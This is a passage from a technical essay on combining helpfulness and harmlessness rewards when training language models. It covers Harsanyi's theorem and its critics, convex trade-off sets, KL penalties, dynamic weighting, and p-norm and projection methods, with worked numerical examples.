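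A developer could measure lottery utilities directly by asking raters to choose between B for certain and a lottery between A and C, and varying the odds until they choose each option half the time. The developer doesn't need to know the shape of the noise, only that raters split evenly when the options are equally good. But raters must handle probabilities sensibly, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list misjudging high and low probabilities among people's well-documented departures from rational choice.

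### The Sen–Weymark objection

Utilities derived from preferences over lotteries still have no common unit, so a developer can make any set of positive weights equal by rescaling the utilities. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to prefer equal weights or any other particular set. Greaves accepts the corresponding criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

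The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that a utility function for lotteries is one way to put numbers on an ordering, and nothing in the theorem shows that differences in utility match real differences in well-being. Suppose v independently measures how helpful or harmless a response is, and lottery utility on each dimension is √v. A response with v = 0.5 on both dimensions then has a total utility of 1.41, while a response with v = 1 on one dimension and 0 on the other has a total of 1, even though both have the same sum of v. Anyone who regards v as the real measure will conclude that the theorem supports a rule that is non-linear in v and favours balance.

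Harsanyi replied that if lottery utilities determine every choice, refusing to call them welfare merely disguises one's utilitarianism. Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was still entitled to his conclusion. In her view, words like "well-being" never referred to one precise numerical scale. She compares them to "twice as big" for a cubic box, which could mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. Adopting the lottery scale makes a vague word precise, and on that reading the dispute is about what the word means.

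John Broome and Mathias Risse tried to answer the objection with formal measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't accept that this feature gives Harsanyi the normative support Harsanyi needs.

Greaves's defence fits helpfulness well, since few people have a settled idea of what makes one answer twice as helpful as another. It works less well for qualities with a natural unit, such as the number of factual errors or the expected number of injuries. A developer who cares about injuries in proportion to their number can't choose another scale just because a weighted sum would be correct on it. The defence also applies only when helpfulness is defined by choices between lotteries, so a developer can't cite Harsanyi to support adding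 Bradley–Terry scores.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI systems with people's aggregated preferences, and they dispute its premises. One of their objections is that people can't always rank their options. Someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom may think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. A single utility function can't represent such incomplete preferences.

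A defender can answer that many decisions don't depend on filling it. In the drain example, B has the highest total at every exchange rate between one ninth and nine units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness. A developer who can't narrow the rate further can still put B first and leave A and C unranked. For harder choices, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to inform the user without pretending to know which option is best. This is partly compatible with a weighted sum, because raters can score a response that lays out the options.

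They also object that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a particular standard, such as following instructions, and that a sum of such judgements need not measure anyone's welfare. If most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, a system trained on their harmlessness labels will probably cause harm. This objection counts more against summing across people than against summing across qualities, because a developer who combines helpfulness and harmlessness wants judgements about particular standards and needn't claim that the total is anyone's welfare. But overlooked discrimination undermines the Pareto condition for qualities too, because two responses with equal scores are equally good overall only if the raters noticed everything relevant.

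For some decisions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with another procedure, such as giving copyright holders a veto over copying or letting the person with the strongest objection decide. They also warn against confusing the rule inside an AI system with the standard for judging its results. Defenders of the sum can use this distinction, because someone who judges outcomes by a weighted sum may still train with a veto if the harm scores are unreliable. The distinction also means that a person may reject Harsanyi's premises and still find a weighted sum good enough for training.

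Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people there are usually willing to trade one value against another. For systems that work across many settings, they see separate reward models with context-dependent weights as a possible intermediate solution. Such weights are hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's theorem. Pitis points out that the theorem's weights are the same in every situation, so they can't vary by prompt if the lotteries range over prompts as well as responses. A defender of fixed weights can reply that the utilities should reflect what is at stake, with larger gaps in harmlessness between responses to a question about chemicals than between responses to one about boiling eggs. Measuring those gaps on one scale would require judgements across prompts, which ordinary preference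 datasets don't contain.

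## The case for a weighted sum from attainable trade-offs

Harsanyi's theorem depends on axioms about ranking lotteries, which a developer can reject. A second argument for the weighted sum uses only the geometry of average scores to show that every Pareto-optimal combination of averages has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. A developer who doubts that overall quality is a weighted sum can therefore still train on weighted sums to find the available trade-offs.

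### Mixing policies fills in the gaps

Fix the distribution of prompts and let V(π) be the list of a policy's average scores, one per dimension. Take any two policies π and π'. A third policy can toss a weighted coin before each answer, following π with probability α and π' otherwise. Its average scores are

αV(π) + (1 − α)V(π').

The developer can reach every point on the straight line between V(π) and V(π') by varying α. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

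Now suppose a policy with averages v* is Pareto optimal. No attainable point is higher than v* on every dimension. The attainable points and the points higher than v* on every dimension are then two convex sets that don't overlap, and a standard theorem says that a flat surface separates them (with two dimensions, a straight line). In other words, there are weights w, not all zero, such that

w · u ≥ w · v

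for every u that is higher than v* on all dimensions and every attainable v. No weight can be negative, because raising u on that dimension would then make the left side as low as we like. Letting u approach v* gives w · v* ≥ w · v, so the policy maximises the weighted sum with weights w.

Conversely, if all the weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This argument doesn't use convexity, so it holds for any set of policies. The result can fail if a weight is zero. For example, with all the weight on helpfulness, responses scoring (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) tie, although the second dominates the first.

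### Agents that take many steps

An agent could toss a coin at the start of a task and follow one of two policies throughout, but it would have to remember the result. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it doesn't need this memory. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and an infinite horizon with a discount factor below 1. Policies may be random but must be stationary, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state. Under these conditions, the attainable lists of expected discounted totals form a convex set, and both halves of the argument hold.

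One of their proofs uses a known result about how often a policy takes each action. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The total for reward k is Σ d(s, a)R_k(s, a), which is linear in d. The possible values of d are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations that set visits to each state equal to starts there plus discounted arrivals. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and a stationary policy can produce it by taking action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/Σ_b d(s, b).

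The paper's running example has two states, each with two actions. The rewards are (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the first state and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the second. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be either one, and the discount factor is 0.5. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have totals of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2).

| Weight on the first reward (weights sum to 1) | Totals of the best policy |
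|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

No weighting selects the policy with totals of (10, 2.5). No other deterministic policy dominates it, but a randomised one does. An agent that takes the second action two thirds of the time in the first state, and always takes the first action in the second state, has totals of (10.5, 4).

Lu, Herman and Yu use this example to explain why weighted sums often find few trade-offs in practice. Nearly all of its Pareto-optimal policies are random, but most algorithms favour deterministic ones. The random policies also maximise the weighted sum only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. At those weights a range of policies ties, and any slight change in the weight makes a single deterministic policy optimal.

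### What the KL penalty adds

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, without a penalty, the highest attainable weighted total is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. The best policy stays the same along each linear piece and can change abruptly where two pieces meet. In the example, raising the weight on the first reward above 1/2 cuts the second total from 8 to 2.

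A KL penalty removes these jumps. For single responses, the closed-form solution gives exactly one optimal policy for each weighting, and its probabilities change smoothly with the weights. As w_j increases, the average score on dimension k changes at a rate of Cov(r_k, r_j)/β, where the covariance is over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The geometric argument still works if we treat closeness to the reference policy as an extra dimension, because the KL divergence of a mixture of two policies from the reference is never more than the corresponding weighted average of their divergences.

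For tasks with many steps, Lu, Herman and Yu add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. They use entropy, but a negative KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every action some probability would also work. They prove that each positive weighting then has exactly one optimal list of total rewards, that this list changes continuously with the weights, and that every Pareto-optimal list is optimal for some weighting. Because the totals include the added term, these policies need not be Pareto optimal on the original rewards. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a stronger entropy term made training more stable, but too strong a term lowered final performance.

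### Unknown scales relabel the weights

As the weights w_k run through all non-negative values, so do the effective weights w_k a_k. Sweeping over all weightings therefore gives the same policies whatever the scales a_k are.

With a KL penalty, the sweep must also vary β or the overall size of the weights. If the helpfulness scores are three times too large, weights of (1/4, 3/4) are equivalent to weights of (1/2, 1/2) on correctly scaled scores with β divided by 1.5. With β fixed and weights that sum to 1, the sweep would find a policy with the right balance, but further from the reference policy than correctly scaled scores would give.

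A developer who picks one weighting in advance has no such protection. In the two-state example, a weight of 0.45 on the first reward selects the policy with totals of (6.5, 8). If the first reward's scale is 25% too large, the same weight selects the policy with totals of (12.5, 2).

When reward scales vary between prompts, they can do more than relabel the weights: they can lower a policy's average score on both objectives. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the model can score (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on the second, (0.5, 0) or (0, 1). If harmlessness has more than twice the effective weight of helpfulness on the first prompt, and less than half on the second, an unpenalised policy chooses (0, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0). Each choice is Pareto optimal for its prompt, but they average (0.25, 0.25), while the opposite choices would average (0.5,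 0.5). No pair of constant weights on these learned rewards would produce the opposite choices, so a sweep over weights would miss them.

### Good on average or good every time

The geometric argument treats two policies as equivalent if their averages are equal, even if users would notice a difference between them. Suppose that in the drain example, response B (instructions with warnings) scores only 0.4 on both dimensions, while A (full instructions) still scores (1, 0) and C (the refusal) scores (0, 1). With weights of w and 1 − w, the totals for A, B and C are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. At least one of A and C always totals 0.5 or more, so without a KL penalty, maximising the weighted sum never selects B.

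Suppose training uses a KL penalty with coefficient β, weights of 1/2 and a reference policy that gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. B's probability after training is then 31% at β = 1, 16% at β = 0.1 and 0.3% at β = 0.02. With any weights that sum to 1, training always makes B less likely than it was in the reference policy, because the three totals average 0.47 and B's total is only 0.4.

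This is correct if we judge by averages, because a coin toss between A and C averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. But with the coin toss, half the users get dangerous instructions without warnings and the other half get no help, so nobody gets a balanced answer.

A deterministic policy can produce the same split. Given 1,000 prompts like this one, it could answer 500 in full and refuse the other 500. The averages would again be (0.5, 0.5), even if all the refusals were on one topic or to one group of users.

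Whether B should lose depends partly on what the scores mean. If they are lottery utilities, B is worse than the coin toss on each dimension, and a developer who prefers B rejects Harsanyi's Pareto condition. If they are Bradley–Terry scores, B's lottery utility could be 0.6 on both dimensions, which would make B better than the coin toss. Each dimension's ranking of the three responses is the same in both cases, so rankings alone can't show which average trade-offs are Pareto optimal.

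A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable needs an objective that depends on more than averages. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality from average returns to whole distributions of returns. Cai, Zhang and colleagues consider this particularly important in applications such as autonomous driving.

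### Do fixed weights miss some trade-offs?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, state that fixed linear weights provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts. This is true and consistent with the convexity result, under which the front has no non-convex regions when every stochastic policy is available. Whether the limitation matters in practice depends on whether a developer's policies are deterministic, restricted by the network or imperfectly trained.

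Deterministic policies can leave gaps in the attainable trade-offs, as the totals of (10, 2.5) show. These gaps matter less when a deterministic policy can behave differently on many similar prompts, because it can then approximate any mixture on average.

Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that sampling from a language model creates a highly non-linear and non-convex mapping from the model's parameters to the objectives. But a non-linear mapping can still have a convex set of outcomes. For example, a model that gives A with probability σ(θ) and C otherwise is non-linear in θ, yet its averages fill the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

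Gaps appear when the network can't represent the mixtures. For example, a model might write two tokens independently, each "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. Two yeses score (1, 0), two noes score (0, 1), and anything else scores (0, 0). The attainable averages are (p², (1 − p)²). At p = 1/2 this is (0.25, 0.25), below the (0.5, 0.5) that a coin toss between two yeses and two noes would give. Every value of p is Pareto optimal within this family, but maximising a weighted sum always gives p = 0 or p = 1.

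In a real language model, the second token can depend on the first, so the first token can determine the kind of answer and bring the model much closer to a mixture. If the network is still too restricted, the developer can train two models and choose between them with a coin toss, but must then host both.

The third possibility, imperfect training, fits the experiments best. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematical problems, with rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. At each training step, their gradient-based method multiplies each objective's weight by a factor that grows with the product of that objective's gradient and the sum of all the gradients. An objective therefore gains weight if it still has a steep gradient or if improving it also helps the others. The table compares this method with fixed equal weights under three reinforcement-learning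 algorithms. Each figure is an average over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints found during training.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
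| RLOO | Changing | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

If one model dominates another that was trained on a positively weighted sum of the same rewards, the second model can't have maximised that sum, because the first model's is higher. This holds whether or not the set of attainable trade-offs is convex. The gains in the table are therefore evidence that changing the weights helps training make progress, but they don't show that it reaches trade-offs that no fixed weighting could.

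The method has a drawback for a developer who wants a particular trade-off, because gradients determine the weights. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2. The units of the rewards also matter, because tripling a reward triples its gradient and makes the part of the update that depends on the square of that gradient nine times as large. The method also omits the KL penalty. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy and the gains were limited.

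Lu, Wang and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the developer's weights on the objectives but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the set of trade-offs found so far. In standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the factor, so it isn't clear how it could affect the GRPO runs.

### Objectives that fall while the total rises

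A weighted total can increase during training while one of its components gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how often this happens. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves after that peak.

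The comparison covered nine existing rules. Five combine the rewards, including fixed linear weights and the gradient-based method above, and four combine the gradients of the separate objectives. The experiments used nine models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion, and six datasets covering mathematics, instruction following, code, safety and summarisation.

Lu and Jiang ran these nine rules and a new one of their own on the MATH-500 problems, using three of the small models. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective harmed. Interference depended more on the model than on the rule. Eighteen of the 19 runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while on Qwen3-1.7B only fixed linear weights caused interference.

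To check that unstable training hadn't caused the decline, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when training on all three objectives with equal weights. Other tasks showed the same pattern. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

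The conciseness reward probably contributed to these declines. A response earns it by being shorter than the average training response so far, so the model has to keep shortening its answers to keep earning it. The geometric argument assumes fixed rewards, so it doesn't apply to a reward that changes during training.

Interference also doesn't prove that a weighted sum has failed. With equal weights, the sum rises whenever a loss of accuracy comes with a larger gain elsewhere, so a fall in accuracy may be consistent with the weights.

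### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when an objective improves. Let s be the combined score, and let one small training step of size η change the policy from p to a new policy proportional to p exp(ηs). For small η, the new probability of each response is approximately

p(1 + η(s − s̄)),

where s̄ is the average score for the prompt. The average of reward r_m therefore changes by about η Cov(r_m, s), averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective, and it declines if they tend to score badly. For a weighted sum, the covariance is Σ w_j Cov(r_m, r_j).

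An unknown reward scale can change the sign of a dimension's covariance with the weighted sum, and so whether that dimension improves or declines. In the original drain example, where B scores 0.9 on both dimensions, each dimension's covariance with the equally weighted sum is 0.07 under the uniform reference policy, so both improve. If the helpfulness scores are multiplied by three, the covariance for harmlessness becomes −0.19 and harmlessness starts to fall. The sign changes when the helpfulness scores are multiplied by about 1.5.

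The law explained only some of the declines in the study. On an instruction-following task, a reward labelled "helpfulness", which was a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 under equal weights, even though its covariance was hardly ever negative. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law describing a single step. This explanation is incomplete, because many small steps with positive covariance should still add up to an improvement. The discrepancy may also come from noisy estimates, large steps, or the difference between changing probabilities directly and changing a network's parameters.

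To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang analyse when training on the total avoids stalling far below the total's maximum. In their bound, stalling is more likely if the model assigns low probability to the best response, if that response has a low combined score, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel. They note that training can succeed on the total without protecting each objective.

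Their remedy, COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the signal that drives the update. It raises an objective's weight while this covariance is below a target, and never lowers the unnormalised weights. With the highest target tested for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy rose from 0.358 with equal weights to 0.435, and its fall from the peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Leaving clarity aside, COVER did slightly worse on an equally weighted sum, with accuracy and conciseness adding up to 1.29, compared with 1.32 for equal weights. But COVER had raised the weight of accuracy to 74% of the total, and a developer who cares most about accuracy may well prefer the resulting trade-off.

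COVER did not prevent or reverse the collapse in the summaries. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested targets both reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and ended above fixed linear weights.

Another remedy is to change the training data. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models to construct preference pairs on which training should improve every objective. It reports an average improvement of 23% in helpfulness and harmlessness over the original dataset. However, pairs without a conflict give the model little guidance about what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

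### Covering many weightings with few models

A sweep over weightings is more robust than a single weighting, so a developer may want to keep several policies available. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues on economic grounds that training on one fixed weighting makes a model less flexible when objectives are uncertain or have several dimensions. But he also finds that building preferences into training can be better when users would struggle to apply them afterwards.

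Without a KL penalty, a few policies can be enough for every weighting, as three are in the two-state example. With the penalty, the best policy changes continuously with the weights, so a finite set can only be approximately optimal. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set, called a portfolio. For every weighting that sums to 1, some policy in the portfolio must achieve at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value of the training objective, minus a small constant δ.

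The construction works because a policy trained for one weighting also does well for nearby ones. Suppose switching from weights w to v changes any policy's objective by at most g. The best policy for w then scores at most g lower under v than under w, and the best policy for v scores at most g higher. Under v, the first policy therefore falls short of the second by at most 2g.

Kim and colleagues space the weights unevenly because small weights need finer steps. On a uniform grid with steps of 0.1, a user who wants weights of (0.95, 0.05) might get (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Their algorithm, PALM, instead uses the values 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, gives at least one objective the value 1, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With μ = 0.5 and α = 16/81, the six values produce 11 weightings for two objectives and 91 for three.

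PALM trains a policy for every weighting on this grid and then keeps a small subset that covers the whole grid. In the example with three objectives, the developer must train 91 policies before discarding any, so the saving comes from hosting fewer models. The number depends on how many objectives there are and how close an approximation the developer wants, and it doesn't grow with the number of users.

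The guarantee also depends on the zero point of the rewards. If one policy scores 1 and the best scores 2, the first achieves 50% of the optimum. Adding 10 to every score changes these to 11 and 12, and the first policy then achieves 92%. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so a guarantee of "90% of the best" has no definite meaning until a developer fixes one, for example by subtracting the score of a reference response.

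## What other combination rules need to know about the rewards

A guarantee of "90% of the best" needs a zero point, but the weighted sum that PALM trains on does not. Most other rules for combining rewards also need zero points, and some need a common unit as well. Among continuous rules that score a response from its own rewards alone, only the weighted sum gives the same KL-regularised policy whatever the unknown shifts are.

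### Which rules survive unknown shifts

Suppose a developer combines the rewards of each response with some rule F and trains on the result. Write r for a response's list of rewards (r_1, ..., r_K) and c for a list of shifts, one per dimension. Training multiplies the odds between two responses with rewards r and r' by exp((F(r) − F(r'))/β). Adding c to both lists leaves the odds unchanged only if

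F(r + c) − F(r' + c) = F(r) − F(r'), and hence F(r + c) − F(r) = F(r' + c) − F(r').

The rule has to work for any rewards that might occur, so F(r + c) − F(r) can depend only on c. Setting r to zero shows that it equals F(c) − F(0). If G(r) stands for F(r) − F(0), then

G(r + c) = G(r) + G(c).

It follows that G(2r) = 2G(r), that G(r/3) = G(r)/3, and that G(qr) = qG(r) for every fraction q. Continuity extends this to every real number. Splitting r into its separate dimensions then gives

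F(r) = F(0) + Σ w_k r_k,

where w_k is the value of G when reward k is 1 and the others are 0. Continuity excludes only pathological functions. Requiring F to increase with each reward would do the same job and would also make the weights positive. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it allows weights that vary by prompt.

Scoring each response by the lower of its two rewards also fails, because adding a constant to one reward can change which response is most likely. In the drain example, with β = 1, the original scores give A, B and C probabilities of 22%, 55% and 22%. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score changes no comparison, but it makes harmlessness the lower reward for all three responses. The probabilities become 16%, 40% and 44%, so the most likely response is now C, the refusal.

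No useful rule of this kind works when the scales are also unknown. Scaling each reward by its own factor a_k changes its weight from w_k to w_k a_k. Tuning β is guaranteed to undo this only if just one weight is nonzero, so the developer would have to train on one reward and ignore the rest.

In social choice theory, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved a parallel result about people. A planner ranks three or more social states using everyone's utilities, subject to four conditions:

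- A state that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- The ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
- Exchanging the utilities of two people makes no difference.
- The ranking stays the same if each person's utility gets a new zero point and all utilities get the same new unit.

Only ranking by the plain sum of utilities satisfies all four. For example, suppose two states have utilities (3, 1) and (2, 2). Swapping the entries of the first pair gives (1, 3). Subtracting 1 from both first entries and 2 from both second entries then leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in the order of their entries. The two states therefore tie, as they do when ranked by sum.

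The third condition makes the weights equal. Equal weights are reasonable when the utilities belong to people, but when they measure qualities of a response, equal weights assume that one unit of helpfulness is worth one unit of harmlessness. If every utility can also have its own unit, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and one person's utility must decide every comparison in which that person has a preference.

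Methods such as GDPO standardise each reward within a group of responses. They are unaffected by shifts and scales because they drop the second condition, so a response's score depends on which other responses are in the group. In the survey chapter *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note that without this condition a voting procedure can produce comparisons of utility as a by-product, but they doubt that the resulting ranking would be adequate for judging what is better.

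### A rule that ignorance permits

This argument identifies the rule that a developer can apply without knowing the zero points, but that rule may not be the right one. Similarly, someone who arrives at half-time without knowing the score can only judge who won the second half, but that is no reason to decide the match on the second half alone.

A developer who wants balanced responses must be able to judge whether a response is worse on harmlessness than on helpfulness. This is a comparison of levels, which unknown shifts in the rewards make meaningless. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) acknowledge that the sum's insensitivity to how utility is distributed is built into the fourth condition. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, goes further, arguing that feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues even when both levels and differences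 are comparable.

The argument therefore gives no independent support to Harsanyi's theorem, which derives the weighted sum from axioms about what is better. The argument also stops applying once the developer has a reference response. Subtracting that response's reward from the others removes the shift, so a policy based on any function of these differences doesn't depend on the shift.

### The log-sigmoid of centred rewards

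Wang and colleagues use reference responses to replace each reward with a probability. They call a response good on dimension k if a rater would prefer it to a reference response y_k on that dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response y to prompt x is good on dimension k with probability σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y_k)).

Their aim is to sample from the reference policy on condition that the response is good on every dimension. By Bayes' rule, the target is proportional to π_ref(y|x) times the probability that y is good on every dimension. They raise that probability to the power 1/β to control the strength of the effect. The usual optimum multiplies π_ref by exp(reward/β), so the reward must be the logarithm of the probability. If the judgements on different dimensions are independent for a given prompt and response, the probabilities multiply, and the reward is

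u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y_k)).

In their earlier example, the two candidates have the same total raw reward, but the probability of being good on both dimensions is 0.81 for the candidate with win rates of 90% and 90%, and 0.45 for the one with 45% and 99%. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the first candidate against the second by 1.8.

Separate labels don't show how often the same rater would approve of a response on both dimensions, so independence is an assumption. It doesn't affect the order in this example, because the first candidate is good on both dimensions at least 80% of the time and the second at most 45%, whatever the dependence. It could matter when the candidates are closer. Under independence, a candidate with rates of 70% and 70% is good on both dimensions 49% of the time, and one with rates of 55% and 90% is good on both 49.5% of the time. Without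 that assumption, the first figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70% and the second from 45% to 55%.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response on a dimension where it is already good. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so each dimension's weight is the probability that the response loses to the reference on that dimension. For the lopsided candidate, the weights are 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness. When a response goes from beating the reference 99% of the time to beating it 99.9% of the time, raw rewards multiply its odds by about 10 and transformed rewards by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses.

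The zero points are essential here. In an ablation on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since shifts cancel.

The rule also uses the scale of each reward model without adjusting it. This is right if the aim is to satisfy raters, since the scale reflects how often they would prefer a response to the reference. It is still a problem for a developer who cares about the underlying quality, because qualities that are easy to judge get larger scales.

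Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for weights on the transformed rewards. They add these rewards unweighted and adjust the references instead. Lowering one dimension's reference makes it easier to beat, so that dimension's reward levels off sooner and training concentrates on the other dimension.

Their experiments used a small version of PaLM 2, now an old language model, and reward models with 220 million parameters. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored it above the untuned model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they tried nine weightings of the raw rewards and reported the best.

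The transformed sum succeeded more often, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 samples. It also did better when the policy had moved little from the reference, where flaws in the reward model are rarely exploited. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute that part of the gain to the preference for balance. Success meant doing well on both dimensions, so the results support the transformation for developers who already want both.

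### The worst dimension and the rules in between

A developer with a stronger preference for balance can train on the worst dimension, min_k r_k. The p-norm rules lie between this and the weighted sum:

(Σ α_k r_k^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1 and weights α_k that sum to 1.

The weighted power mean with exponent p equals the weighted sum at p = 1 and approaches the lowest reward as p falls towards minus infinity. The rewards must be non-negative because powers of negative numbers may be undefined when p is not 1.

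A p-norm rule with p = 1/2 and equal weights gives response A in the drain example, which scores 1 and 0, a combined score of 0.25 instead of the plain average of 0.5. Moving the zero point by adding 1 to every score raises A's combined score to 1.46 and its average to 1.5, so the penalty for imbalance falls from 0.25 to 0.04. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes a p-norm rule practically a weighted average.

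These rules also need a common unit, since multiplying the harmlessness scores by three can change which dimension is worst. For rankings based on people's welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that gains need not be comparable between people if levels are. Similar axioms then lead to leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. KL-regularised training needs more than this ranking, because the policy depends on how much higher one response's worst score is than another's.

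### Reaching a non-linear target with weighted sums

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies p-norm rules to a policy's average rewards instead of to the rewards of each response. Averaging over prompts turns the shifts c_k(x) into one unknown constant per dimension. The paper fixes these constants by assuming that some base policy has the same known average reward on every dimension, which treats that policy as equally good on all of them.

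The developer then chooses a target, namely all lists of averages whose p-norm is at least c. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the point in the target nearest to the current averages.
2. Use the direction from the averages to that point as weights.
3. Find the best policy for the weighted sum with those weights, and update the averages.

If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8 and the target is at least 0.6 on both dimensions, the nearest point that meets the target is (0.6, 0.8), so the next round puts all the weight on the first dimension. Each round needs only a policy for a weighted sum, which multi-objective decoding can build from existing specialists without further training. The averages include the KL penalty. With unlimited data, the difference between the distance to the target after T rounds and the smallest attainable distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

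Xiong and Singh tested seven rounds of this method on LLaMA-2-7B. The next table gives the distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding used α directly as the weights of a linear combination. Direct training used reinforcement learning on the p-norm of each response's rewards.

| Weights α | Projection | Multi-objective decoding | Rewarded soups | Direct training |
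|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

The projection method minimises this distance, which the two linear methods were not designed to do. In the version tested, the policy in every round is also a multi-objective decoding policy, with weights chosen by the algorithm. The advantage over ordinary multi-objective decoding therefore seems to come from searching for suitable weights rather than from abandoning weighted sums. With harmlessness and humour, projection and ordinary multi-objective decoding were within 0.006 of each other at three of the five settings, and projection was clearly better at the other two.

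Direct training probably did badly because it replaced negative rewards with zero. Responses scored −3 and −1 then get the same reward, and how often this happens depends on where each reward model's zero lies.

For the worst-dimension rule, Xiong and Singh compared projection with a method that trains on the minimum directly. Projection had the higher minimum on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but the lower one on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146), although they describe projection as better overall. The developer also has to guess c. If c differs from the best attainable minimum by δ, then under the theorem for two objectives the result can fall short of that minimum by up to 2.4δ.

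Xiong and Singh also propose learning α by asking people which objective differs most between two responses. In their model, the probability of naming objective k is proportional to exp(α_k |Δr_k|). If the reward for objective k has an unknown scale a_k, the fitted weight is α_k/a_k, ignoring the requirement that the weights sum to 1. The scale cancels in a weighted sum, as it does when a developer fits weights to overall choices. In a p-norm, a factor of a_k^(p−1) remains, so the rewards still need a common unit when p is below 1, even if the weights are learned this way.

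### The Nash product

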